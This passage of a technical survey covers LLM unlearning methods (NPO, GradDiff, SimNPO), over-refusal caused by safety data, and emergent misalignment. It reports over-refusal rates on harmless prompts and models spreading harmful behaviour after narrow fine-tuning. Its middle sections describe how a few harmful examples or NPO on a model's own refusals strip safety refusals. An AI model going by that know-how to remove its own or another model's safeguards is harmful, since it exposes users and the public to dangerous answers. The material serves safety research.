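### Negative preference optimization

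Zhang and colleagues designed NPO to slow this down. They started from direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. A forget set has only rejected answers, so they dropped the preferred one from the formula. Let π_ref be the model before the run and let

r = log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

be the change in the log-probability of the text so far. The loss is then the average of

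−(2/β) log σ(−βr) = (2/β) log(1 + e^(βr))

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and β is a positive constant. This loss has a floor at zero. Its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

W = 2σ(βr)

At the start r is 0 and W is 1, so NPO and gradient ascent take the same first step. As the text becomes less probable, r turns negative and W shrinks. If β is close to zero, W stays near 1 for a long time, so NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

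The table shows how this works for β = 0.1, assuming that a step at full weight lowers the log-probability of the text by 1 nat (the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit).

| Fall in log-probability | Weight W | Steps with gradient ascent | Steps with NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | 0.54 | 10 | 14 |
| 20 nats | 0.24 | 20 | 42 |
| 50 nats | 0.013 | 50 | 760 |
| 100 nats | 0.00009 | 100 | 110,000 |

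NPO makes an enormous difference late in the run but only a small one early on. If the right amount of forgetting is a fall of 10 or 20 nats, NPO gives the developer perhaps twice as many steps in which to stop. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) reports results that fit this pattern. At K = 100, the smallest amount of unlearning tested, Qwen-7B still leaked about 87 per cent of the test strings planted in its training data, with either method. At K = 400, the next setting, gradient ascent had reduced every score to exactly zero, while NPO still gave usable results.

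Zhang and colleagues also proved a theorem about the two speeds. It concerns a logistic model with two classes, trained by plain gradient descent with a fixed step size η and no retain term. The n forget examples must be linearly independent, which requires at least as many input dimensions as examples. The inputs and the starting weights must have bounded length, the inputs must not be too short, and any two different inputs must be nearly orthogonal, with a dot product of at most a constant divided by n. For NPO, η must also be no more than 1. If D(t) is the size of the change in the model's scores on the forget set after t steps, then up to constants

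gradient ascent: D(t) ≈ ηt / √n

NPO: D(t) ≈ √n · log(1 + ηt/n)

"Exponentially slower" means that the number of steps NPO needs to travel a given distance grows exponentially with the distance. But the distance still grows as the logarithm of the number of steps, which has no upper limit, so even in the theorem NPO never stops moving.

The theorem's assumptions leave out much of what matters in a language model. Texts about similar subjects are far from orthogonal, and the theorem measures only movement on the forget set, not damage elsewhere. AdamW also divides gradients by their recent size, so if all gradients shrank by the same factor for long enough, the division would cancel the effect of W. In a run of 60 steps, the running average still includes the large early gradients, so some of the slowdown should remain.

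In the 2024 experiments on TOFU, NPO and its variants were the only methods to pass the test on the 5 per cent task. Their scores levelled off after several epochs, while those of gradient ascent crashed. The learning rate may have contributed to that plateau. It rose during the first epoch and then fell steadily to zero, so the last three of the ten epochs accounted for only about a tenth of the learning rate summed over the run.

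In NPO, the weight depends on r, which is a sum over all the tokens of a text. A fall of 20 nats in r leaves each token of a 20-token answer with 37 per cent of its original probability on average, but each token of a 200-token passage with 90 per cent. NPO reduces the weight equally in both cases, although the tokens of the long passage have barely changed. As Di Gennaro and colleagues describe it, SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for length. In its simplest form, it replaces r with the average log-probability per token, (1/|y|) log π_θ(y|x), where |y| is the number of tokens. The slowdown then begins at the same average probability per token whatever the length of the text, but SimNPO still only slows the fall and does not stop it.

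### Adding a retain term

GradDiff, short for gradient difference, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set:

minimise average of log π_θ(y|x) on the forget set − λ · average of log π_θ(y|x) on the retain set

The second part of the loss pulls the model back when it gets worse at retained text. In the softmax classifier, the pull from a retained example is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability of its right answer, so the pull is weak while q is close to 1 and strengthens only after the model has started to get worse at that example. The combined loss still has no lower bound, because the model can go on predicting the retained text well while the probability of the forget set keeps falling.

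The pull works less well when the model has more to forget. Wang and colleagues combined gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on retained text. For Llama-2-7B, the general ability score fell from 0.63 to 0.54 when the model had to forget 1 per cent of the authors, and to zero at 5 and 10 per cent. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) analyses this mixture of ascent and descent near the original model and derives a condition under which random variation between batches can drive the model away from it. The condition depends on how the forget and retain sets interact, so a developer can't judge the risk from the forget set alone.

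A retain term can also stop the forgetting too early. Yin and colleagues tested 14 unlearning methods, including NPO and GradDiff, on three sizes of Llama 3. For each model they measured how far the correct token led its strongest competitor at the most uncertain point of an answer. In 41 of the 42 combinations, the unlearned model still favoured the forgotten answers more than the retrained reference did. The exception was GradDiff on the 8-billion-weight model, which had lost its general abilities. They argue that the methods settle where the forget and retain terms balance, so more epochs of the same training wouldn't help. Their proof assumes that the retain term keeps the forgotten answers above a certain level, but direct measurements that don't rely on this assumption support the conclusion in 34 of the 42 cases.

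### What happened on MUSE in 2026

In 2024 it was reasonable to think NPO had solved the collapse. Di Gennaro and colleagues have since rerun these methods on MUSE, using the settings recommended in the methods' own papers and code. The table gives each method's score for factual knowledge, out of 100, at the end of each run.

| Model | News: forget set | News: retain set | Books: forget set | Books: retain set |
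|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.5 | 54.9 | 47.1 | 69.1 |
| Retrained reference | 32.6 | 55.3 | 30.3 | 68.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GradDiff | 25.3 | 34.4 | 0 | 41.2 |
| NPO with retain term | 51.8 | 44.4 | 23.3 | 67.7 |
| SimNPO | 45.8 | 37.0 | 0 | 47.8 |

Plain NPO ended with no retained knowledge on either dataset, as did gradient ascent. This is compatible with the theorem, which shows that NPO diverges more slowly but does not determine where a run of fixed length will end. It is, however, evidence against the idea that a developer can choose NPO and leave it running. The scores come from the final models, so an earlier checkpoint of the same run might have been usable.

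NPO had probably changed the weights less than gradient ascent had. When Di Gennaro and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits, which wipes out small changes, the NPO model's score on the news forget set rose from 0 to 29.4, while the gradient-ascent model's score stayed at 0. The NPO model's collapse was therefore partly reversible, like some of the collapses Xu and colleagues produced.

The retain term made the larger difference. On the books, adding one to NPO raised retained knowledge from 0 to 67.7, almost the original model's level. On the news articles, the same combination kept most of the retained knowledge but left far more of the forget set in the model than the reference model has. SimNPO also avoided collapse, but developers usually pair it with a retain term, so this result doesn't show that its weight alone would have prevented collapse.

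On TOFU, neither method collapsed in the reruns. General ability fell from 0.63 to 0.46 after gradient ascent and to 0.53 after NPO. These averages understate the damage, because the probability of the correct answers on the retain set fell from 0.99 to 0.19 with gradient ascent and to 0.40 with NPO. Zhang and colleagues had seen gradient ascent collapse on the same benchmark, so whether a collapse appears depends on the settings and on where the schedule ends.

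### How the learning rate changes the window

The theorem's two formulas contain η and t only as the product ηt, so halving the learning rate should double the number of steps in which the model is acceptable, without making the model any better during those steps. Zhang and colleagues found roughly this in experiments on a small artificial classification problem. Changing the learning rate changed how many steps a method took to get closest to the retrained reference, but was less likely to change the trade-off between forgetting and retaining. To keep gradient ascent stable for 2,000 steps, they had to use a learning rate 10 times lower than NPO's in one version of the problem and 500 times lower in the other.

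A lower learning rate gives the developer more checkpoints to choose from but makes the run longer. Di Gennaro and colleagues observed the same effect with margin self-correction, their method with a built-in stopping rule.

If the developer fixes the number of steps instead, the learning rate determines where the run ends. In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran GradDiff on TOFU for ten epochs at a series of learning rates and evaluated each model only at the end. Low rates left the knowledge in place, and high rates destroyed retained abilities. For a model with 3 billion weights and AdamW, the best rate was 0.00002 for forgetting 1 per cent of TOFU's fictional authors, 0.00001 for 5 per cent and 0.000005 for 10 per cent, in runs of about 25, 125 and 250 steps respectively. If only the product of learning rate and number of steps mattered, the best rate would halve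 whenever the number of steps doubled. It did so between the last two runs. Between the first two it also halved, but the number of steps increased fivefold, so the rule is at best approximate.

On the 10 per cent task, even the best learning rate failed. The model scored 0.25 for removal, compared with 0.64 for the retrained reference. The next rate in the series was twice as high and gave a worse overall result. If a good rate existed for that run, it lay between those two.

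The choice of optimiser matters as well as the learning rate. AdamW scales each weight's update separately, while SOAP accounts for how the entries of a weight matrix vary together. Choi and colleagues found that SOAP worked over a wider range of learning rates, and the same rate, 0.00002, was best for both model sizes and all three forget sets. On the task where AdamW had failed, SOAP raised removal to 0.61, but general ability was 0.48, well below the reference's 0.67.

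Another option is to slow only the forgetting. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) gives the forget set a smaller step size than the retain set, η_f = cη_r with c below 1. This makes each forget update smaller relative to the retain update that opposes it, much as a larger λ does in GradDiff. The developer has to choose c, and if it is too small, the unwanted knowledge stays in the model, as it does when the learning rate is too low.

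## Sudden changes in refusal training and safety fine-tuning

The updates in refusal training shrink as the model learns to refuse, so the training cannot diverge as gradient ascent does. But the model's behaviour can still change suddenly, and the model can also start refusing harmless requests.

### How refusals respond to more safety data

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, describes an experiment that varied the amount of safety data used in training. Meta trained six models for two epochs each on the same 900,000 or so examples of helpful behaviour, plus 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of a pool of about 100,000 safety examples. It then graded their answers with two reward models, networks that predict how people would rate an answer. As the amount of safety data increased, the average safety score rose substantially, while average helpfulness stayed roughly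 constant.

Over-refusal rose too, although the helpfulness average didn't show it. On ordinary prompts, the rate rose from 0.006 to 0.05 per cent, or from one refusal to eight. Meta also wrote 210 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe. On these, the rate rose from 15 to 27 per cent. This curve is gradual, since the entire rise is 12 points.

The pattern is different for single prompts. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks for spicy jokes for a comedy roast. In another, the user asks the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invites her out for a slice. The table gives the reward models' scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

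| Share of safety data | Roast: safety | Roast: helpfulness | Pizza: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

The roast answer changes between 10 and 25 per cent, when the model begins to open with a refusal. The pizza answer changes only between 50 and 100 per cent, when the model declines to discuss her opinions at all. Meta picked these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common such jumps are, but they do show how a smooth average can arise. Suppose prompt i switches from an answer to a refusal at dose d_i. The refusal rate at dose d is then

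R(d) = share of prompts with d_i ≤ d

The width of this curve depends on how spread out the switching points are, even if each prompt switches abruptly. A developer who cares about the overall refusal rate can stop partway up the curve. But if the developer needs the model to keep answering a particular kind of question, such as nurses' questions about overdoses, those prompts may all switch to refusals at nearly the same dose.

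With 25 per cent of the safety data, the model refused the roast request and then offered some milder jokes. OpenAI made partial answers an explicit aim in 2025, when it moved from refusals to what it calls safe completions in training GPT-5. The training rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. A refusal rate is a poor target metric for such a run because it counts every partial answer as either a refusal or full compliance. The developer needs a metric that measures how much harmful detail an answer contains.

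In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested much smaller doses. They fine-tuned three open models with 7 or 13 billion weights on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. A few hundred safety examples, about 3 per cent of the mix, made the models substantially safer without making them significantly worse on standard benchmarks. With too many, the models began to refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds. Bianchi and colleagues measured this on 50 prompts from an early version of XSTest, a collection of such questions. With that many prompts, the standard error is about 7 percentage points when the true refusal rate is one half, so the test could miss a moderate jump in refusals.

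Both experiments trained a new model for each dose rather than following one model through a run. With 2,000 safety examples, Bianchi and colleagues' training comes to about 690 steps. They evaluated every 50 steps but chose the checkpoint by validation loss, which may not change noticeably when refusals appear. Their results are therefore useful for deciding how much safety data to use, but offer very little guidance on when to stop.

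The right amount of safety data also varies between models. Meta found in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that models with 8 billion weights needed a larger share of safety data than models with 70 billion to reach comparable safety.

Over-refusal remains common in some newer open models. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) reports over-refusal rates on XSTest of 42 per cent for Mistral-7B and 51.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B before any further training. These rates are not comparable with Meta's 27 per cent, which was measured on different prompts, and neither set of prompts resembles everyday use. The choice of prompts matters greatly, since the same Llama 2 experiment gave a rate of 0.05 per cent on one set and 27 per cent on another.

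### How few examples remove refusals

A model can lose its refusals much faster than it learns them. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, fine-tuned two open chat models for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of 520 harmful prompts that the model answered without using any phrase from a list of refusal phrases.

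| Harmful examples | Llama-2-7B-chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% |

Nearly all of the change happened at or below the smallest dose, 10 examples. The experiment has no measurements between 0 and 10 examples, so it doesn't show the shape of the curve in that range.

The curve is less steep when other data dilutes the harmful examples. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,000 examples, most of them from an ordinary task, and varied the share of harmful ones. The model gave unsafe answers to 2.4 per cent of malicious prompts when no examples were harmful, and to 16.4, 17.6, 24.4 and 46.8 per cent when the harmful share was 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent. The largest increase came between 15 and 20 per cent, but each figure comes from a separate training run, and similar runs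 can differ by several points. When Yang and colleagues held the harmful share at 10 per cent and varied the total from 500 to 2,500 examples, the rate of unsafe answers varied between 12.4 and 17.6 per cent with no clear trend.

The share of harmful examples seems to matter more than their number. In Yang and colleagues' runs, 200 harmful examples among 1,000 produced 46.8 per cent unsafe answers, while 250 among 2,500 produced 12.4 per cent. Peng and colleagues got an even stronger effect by adding safe examples, which served as a retain set. After ten epochs of training on 100 harmful and 100 safe examples together, the attack success rate was 0.2 per cent for Llama 2 and 1.3 per cent for Vicuna.

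### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues offer a geometric account of why safety fails so abruptly. They take a finished chat model with weights θ, add random noise of increasing size, and measure the attack success rate S at each size:

f(α) = S(θ + α·d̂)

The direction d̂ is random, with each layer's part rescaled to have the same norm as that layer's weights. At α = 0.1, the weights in every layer have moved by a tenth of their norm.

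On all four chat models they tested, S stayed low for small α and then rose steeply, almost like a step. They call the flat region the safety basin. Yang and colleagues define it more formally as the set of perturbations, up to a maximum size in each direction, for which S stays at or below a chosen threshold. The edge of the basin therefore depends partly on the threshold, but only slightly if S rises steeply there.

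The edge may be less sharp than it looks. Peng and colleagues divided each axis into 20 steps and used 80 harmful prompts at each point. If those steps cover the range from −0.5 to 0.5, neighbouring points are 0.05 apart, or a twentieth of the weights' length, so the results can't show whether the change between them is abrupt or gradual.

To compare models, Peng and colleagues use a score called VISAGE, short for volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation:

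VISAGE = average of (100 − S(α)), for α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, where S(α) < 100

They average this over three random directions. A higher score means a safer neighbourhood. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85.3 and Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 scored 82.0. Vicuna-7B-v1.5 has two scores in the paper, 73.3 and 77.4.

The last condition in the formula limits what a developer can learn from VISAGE. Suppose one model is perfectly safe up to α = 0.1 in either direction and fails completely beyond that, while another is perfectly safe up to 0.4 before failing completely. Taken literally, the formula leaves out every point of complete failure, so both models score 100. Without the condition, they would score 20 and 80. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as a measure of the basin's average depth and leave its width to future work. A developer deciding when to stop would want to know the width, because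 it is the distance to the edge.

The basin also depends on the prompt. When Peng and colleagues removed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) from the older Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1, its VISAGE score fell from 74.1 to 20.8, although the weights were the same. The region around the model also wasn't flat for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. Small random changes to the weights often made these attacks fail.

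The metric may also contribute to the step. Searching for refusal phrases classifies each answer as either a refusal or not, and it can classify answers wrongly. A Llama 2 base model without safety training seemed to refuse some requests because it repeated its system prompt, which contained words the search looks for. But Peng and colleagues also found basins with other safety metrics, and they report that the models still wrote fluently outside the basin, so broken text doesn't explain the result.

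Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, found basins for mathematics and coding too, all inside a larger basin of basic abilities. The basins appeared on benchmarks that grade generated answers, while benchmarks based on likelihood gave smooth curves. Peng and colleagues reported that general ability declines gradually under random noise and concluded that the basin is particular to safety. Their choice of benchmarks may explain the gradual decline, because they tested ability with multiple-choice questions, which researchers often score by likelihood.

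### Random directions and training directions

A removal run doesn't move the weights at random, so the width of a basin in random directions might be a poor predictor of how soon training will leave it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the path of a training run lies in a very small part of the space of possible weights, and that a random direction is almost at right angles to that part. They give the typical cosine between two random directions in n dimensions as √(2/(πn)). For 7 billion weights this is about 0.00001, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction.

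For small moves, the change in a smooth safety score is roughly the distance moved, times the steepest slope, times the cosine of the angle between the move and the steepest direction. A training run that followed the steepest direction exactly would therefore need to move only about one hundred-thousandth as far as a typical random perturbation to produce the same change. No real run is that efficient, and the approximation fails for large moves, but the calculation still shows how ten examples could undo a behaviour that survives a lot of random noise.

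To trace an actual fine-tuning path, Peng and colleagues saved Llama 2 after each of five epochs on 100 harmful examples and projected the checkpoints onto the line from the first model to the last. Each epoch took the model further from its starting point until it was outside the basin. They saved only one checkpoint per epoch, so we can't tell how many training steps the crossing took. They conclude that the model stays safe as long as training keeps it inside the basin, but this is close to circular, because the basin is defined as the region where the model is safe.

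Yang and colleagues argue that the basin is narrow in some directions and wide in others. They define an alignment direction as the difference between the model's weights with and without safety training. The model stayed safe when its weights were moved a long way in this direction, but quickly became unsafe when they were moved in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. Their method, AsFT, penalises the part of each update that is orthogonal to the alignment direction. In an experiment with 20 per cent harmful data, it reduced unsafe answers from 46.8 to 6.0 per cent and left accuracy on the ordinary task almost unchanged.

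Their geometric evidence is weaker than that result. The cosine between the alignment direction and harmful updates averaged 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions, which they take to show that harmful updates are unusually orthogonal. But both angles are within half a degree of 90. Truly random directions in so many dimensions should also have a cosine nearer 0.00001, so the comparison depends on how they made the random updates or calculated the cosines.

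A random-direction score could still be useful if it predicted what happens in training. As evidence that it does, Peng and colleagues report that Llama 2 has a higher VISAGE score than Vicuna and a slightly lower attack success rate after training on each amount of harmful data. But they compare only two models, the differences are between 1 and 4 points on the 520 prompts, and Vicuna was already slightly less safe before this training.

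Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give better evidence from harmless training data in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 ordinary instructions, choosing examples by the size of each one's gradient, which indicates how strongly the example changes the weights. They measured VISAGE with 100 random directions.

| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B: VISAGE | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: VISAGE | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success |
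|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Medium gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| Random choice | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |

Within each model, a lower VISAGE score goes with a higher attack success rate. But both are measured after training, and a model that already answers more harmful prompts tends to have a lower VISAGE score for that reason alone. The scores also aren't comparable between models, since Qwen with medium gradients has both a higher VISAGE score and a higher attack success rate than Llama with medium gradients.

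The attack success rates suggest that a model does not lose its refusals on all prompts at the same point. If it did, most runs would end near 0 or 100 per cent. Bach and colleagues' runs ended between 5 and 18 per cent, and the diluted runs of Yang and colleagues between 12 and 47. These models had lost some refusals and kept others, which is consistent with prompts switching at different points. The loss of refusals during training can therefore be partial even where random noise produces a step.

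VISAGE would also take a lot of compute to measure during a run. With three directions, 20 points on each and 80 prompts at each point, one checkpoint requires 4,800 generated answers. That would be enough to test the unperturbed model on 80 harmful prompts at 60 checkpoints.

### Unlearning refusals on one topic

Sometimes the developer wants the model to refuse less. A company that tests computer security, for example, may need a model that discusses attacks but still refuses other dangerous requests. Mushtaq and colleagues tried this with NPO. They used each model's own refusals on one topic as the forget set, so training made those refusals less likely without showing the model any harmful answers.

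For cybersecurity, the forget set held 620 refusals from Mistral-7B and 700 from Qwen2.5-7B. Refusals of harmful cybersecurity prompts fell from 67 to 6 per cent in Mistral and from 93 to 10 per cent in Qwen. Refusals on most other topics changed little. The main exception was a category that Mushtaq and colleagues call safety, where Mistral's refusals fell from 94 to 64 per cent.

The effect of unlearning refusals in that safety category, with a forget set drawn from 637 prompts, spread much further. Mushtaq and colleagues then repeated the run with retain data made up of refusals from the other topics and some harmless instructions. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused, to the nearest whole number.

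| Topic | Mistral: before | Mistral: after | Mistral: with retain data | Qwen: before | Qwen: after | Qwen: with retain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | 94 | 37 | 41 | 98 | 18 | 16 |
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 10 | 70 | 93 | 13 | 55 |
| Bias | 97 | 40 | 57 | 100 | 62 | 70 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 97 | 94 | 100 | 71 | 83 |
| Medical and legal | 46 | 17 | 26 | 42 | 33 | 38 |
| Privacy | 28 | 10 | 18 | 32 | 25 | 25 |
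| Sensitive content | 23 | 17 | 33 | 35 | 7 | 12 |

After the run without retain data, both models refused fewer cybersecurity prompts than prompts on the targeted topic. Retain data restored all of the cybersecurity refusals Mistral had lost but only about half of Qwen's. It restored 30 per cent of the lost refusals on bias in Mistral and 21 per cent in Qwen. These are the best results from three ratios of forget to retain data, so a developer who picked one ratio in advance might do worse.

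Mushtaq and colleagues had a stopping rule: they accepted a checkpoint only if its accuracy on five subjects from MMLU, a general knowledge test, had dropped by less than 3 per cent. In the run on safety refusals without retain data, Qwen's MMLU accuracy only fell from 71.7 to 71.5 per cent, but its refusals on cybersecurity, a neighbouring topic, fell from 93 to 13 per cent. The checkpoint still passed because MMLU does not measure refusals.

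For Qwen, Mushtaq and colleagues also tracked how far the probabilities for the first token of an answer had moved from those of the original model. On the other topics, the difference grew as training went on. Stopping earlier should therefore have limited the spread to those topics, but left more refusals on the target topic.

They suggest that the spread depends on how similarly the model represents the topics. In an early layer of Mistral, the direction for cybersecurity was most similar to the representations of safety prompts, while the direction for safety overlapped with every other topic. The loss of refusals followed the same pattern. This evidence is only suggestive because it covers two target topics, but a developer could compare the representations before the run starts and add retain data for the topics most at risk.

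Over-refusal moved with the other refusals in these runs. Qwen's refusal rate on XSTest fell from 51.5 to 10.5 per cent when it lost its safety refusals, and was 18 per cent with retain data. But the two don't have to move together. When Mushtaq and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on compliant answers instead, again with retain data, it refused 99 per cent of harmful cybersecurity prompts and only 11.5 per cent of XSTest prompts.

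### Realignment after a bad fine-tuning

Some of the fastest changes come from safety fine-tuning that removes a broad disposition. In the insecure-code experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and produced emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful behaviour to unrelated subjects. Other groups have reproduced this effect, but Rao and colleagues' finding about response length makes the speed of recovery less certain.

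The researchers next trained the misaligned model on correct answers, four at a time. After 35 steps on secure code, only 0.1 per cent of its answers to 44 test questions counted as misaligned, and this was a single ambiguous case. After 35 steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, the figure was 0.5 per cent. Thirty-five steps of four examples make 140 examples, although the paper also gives totals of 120 and 200. Even the largest total is only about 3 per cent of the number of examples that caused the misalignment.

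Causing misalignment took a large share of bad data. With the total fixed at 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was wrong. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested whether a different learning-rate schedule could teach the narrow task without the broader misalignment. None of the 29 schedules they tried on one model and one kind of data improved behaviour outside that task without raising the training loss.

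The metric in the OpenAI experiment tends to make recovery look sudden. A grader model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for malice, and only a 4 or a 5 counted as misaligned, so an answer that improved from 4 to 3 no longer counted as misaligned. The researchers also replaced incoherent answers, refusals and absurd jokes with new samples before scoring.

Recovery was slower on 179 questions about a wider range of bad behaviour. Every measure improved during the training on secure code, but some had not returned to normal after 180 steps, five times as long as the main score took to recover. By the end, the model trained on correct health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Health advice had mostly stopped the misbehaviour from spreading to other subjects, but had done less to remove the original habit.

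The internal measurements are consistent with this. The researchers had identified a feature, a direction in the model's internal activity, that is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and is more active in misaligned models. Training on health advice reduced the feature's activity, but not to its original level.

Such features may explain why so little training is enough. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, changed the strength of single features in four open models without any training. This brought misaligned models back almost to normal, and the reverse change made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. If a broad disposition depends on a few features, a short training run that shifts them can change the model's answers on many subjects at once. A developer who stops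 when the main score reaches zero could still have a model that writes insecure code.

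## Overshoot, collateral damage and which comes first

Whether a run has overshot depends on its target level. A developer can set that level in three ways, and a model that meets one target may have forgotten far too much by another.

### Three possible targets

The simplest target is a fixed level, such as 25 per cent on WMDP, which is m* in the earlier cost formula. The overshoot is then m* − m(s), where m(s) is the score of the model that the developer keeps. Choosing m* is difficult because the obvious candidates, zero and the score expected from guessing, can both be wrong.

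A second target is the model's performance on unseen data. The developer collects examples that resemble the forget set but were never in the training data, and calculates

average loss on the forget set − average loss on the unseen examples

A positive result means the model does worse on the removed examples than on ones it never saw. The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. If the unseen examples are news articles from a later year, the model may predict them badly because they describe events after its training, which would make the overshoot look smaller than it is.

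The third target is the retrained reference, which is rarely available outside experiments. If the reference scores m_ref on the forget set, the overshoot is m_ref − m(s).

An experiment on image classifiers shows how far apart these targets can be. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, removed half of the couch pictures from the training data of a model that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. The retrained reference recognised 47.4 per cent of the removed pictures, because it had learned what couches look like from the other half. It recognised 49.6 per cent of the couches in the test set, so the second and third targets are nearly equal. A developer who aimed for zero, or for the 1 per cent expected from guessing, would have overshot by more than 45 points. Zero would be the right target only if the developer had removed every couch picture, since a model that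 is never trained on a label does not learn to predict it.

### How forgetting too much reveals what was removed

Overshoot can defeat the purpose of a removal run. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, object to measuring forgetting by how much the loss changes, because a large change can make the removed example more noticeable. They call this the Streisand effect.

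Their own definition compares the scrubbed model with one that never saw the data. Let w be the weights, D the full training data, D_r the retain set and S the procedure that removes the forget set. Let f be a readout function, meaning anything an attacker might calculate from the weights. The removal is perfect for f if there is some other procedure S₀, which makes no use of the forget set, such that

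KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) ) = 0

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two probability distributions are identical. The definition compares distributions because training is partly random and can produce many different weights from the same data. When the divergence is zero, an attacker who uses f can do no better than chance at telling whether the model trained on the forget set.

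A useless model can also pass this test, for example one whose weights are all set to the same constant. Golatkar and colleagues therefore minimise the loss on the retain set plus λ times the divergence. Their experiments show that a model can always be made to forget more, but that doing so lowers its accuracy.

Language models reveal what was removed in similar ways. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) lists stock refusals and extreme spikes in perplexity as strong evidence that a text was in the forget set. In *FAME* (2025), a benchmark about fictional actors, one unlearned model responds to questions about the removed actors by saying that it has no access to the information. Anyone who compares these responses with its other answers can guess which actors the developer removed.

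Overshoot can reveal the removed answer. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, turned 84 questions about TOFU's forgotten authors into multiple-choice questions and reworded the correct answers. They picked the option to which an unlearned Phi-1.5 model gave the lowest probability. After NPO, when one option had a very low probability, it was often the correct answer, because the training had made the correct answer less probable than the wrong ones.

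Stopping at the right level doesn't prevent every leak. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) describes attackers who can query the model before and after the removal. By comparing the two versions, they identified removed data better than standard attacks on the original model could. This worked even when the second model was an image classifier retrained from scratch, which by definition has no overshoot relative to the reference. A developer who has to prove a deletion faces the same problem. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* points out that if the two versions differ enough to prove the deletion, they also differ enough to expose the data to anyone who can see the difference.

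### Measuring overshoot over a whole run

The overshoot of the final model doesn't show what would have happened if the run had continued. In *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning*, Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues (2026) followed two methods past their target. They worked with an image classifier, and their forget set (the data to be removed) was the 10 per cent of training images with the most influence on it. The first method, adaptive gradient unlearning (AGU), makes larger changes to weights that are more sensitive to the forget set. The second, SRAGU, is their modification of AGU, which also reduces the changes to layers that appear undertrained or overfitted.

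Their target metric is the distance from the retrained reference on the worst example in the forget set:

ε(t) = max over x of ‖p_t(· | x) − p_ref(· | x)‖₁

For each image x, this adds up the absolute differences between the two models' class probabilities, which gives a number between 0 and 2. The first-hitting time is the first step at which the distance is no larger than a chosen target:

t_ε = min{ t : ε(t) ≤ ε_target }

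The overshoot is the furthest the model drifts out again afterwards:

OS = max over t ≥ t_ε of ε(t) − ε_target

A distance has no direction, so a positive OS could mean that the model forgot too much or that it differs from the reference in some other way.

In most of their other experiments, the run ends as soon as ε reaches the target. The first-hitting time is then the last step, so the maximum covers a single value at or below the target, and the formula would give zero or less for every method, however unstable. Partohaghighi and colleagues therefore switched off early stopping, ran both methods for 120 steps and measured after every step, with a target of 0.22. For the same reason, good final scores from runs with early stopping don't show how much damage a late stop would do.

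AGU first reached the target at step 92 on average and later overshot it by 0.047, about a fifth of the target value. SRAGU reached it at step 72 and overshot by 0.019. The average divergence from the reference on the forget set followed the same pattern. AGU's fell from 0.278 at the start to 0.167 at step 60, then rose to 0.198 by step 120, while SRAGU's stayed close to its lowest value.

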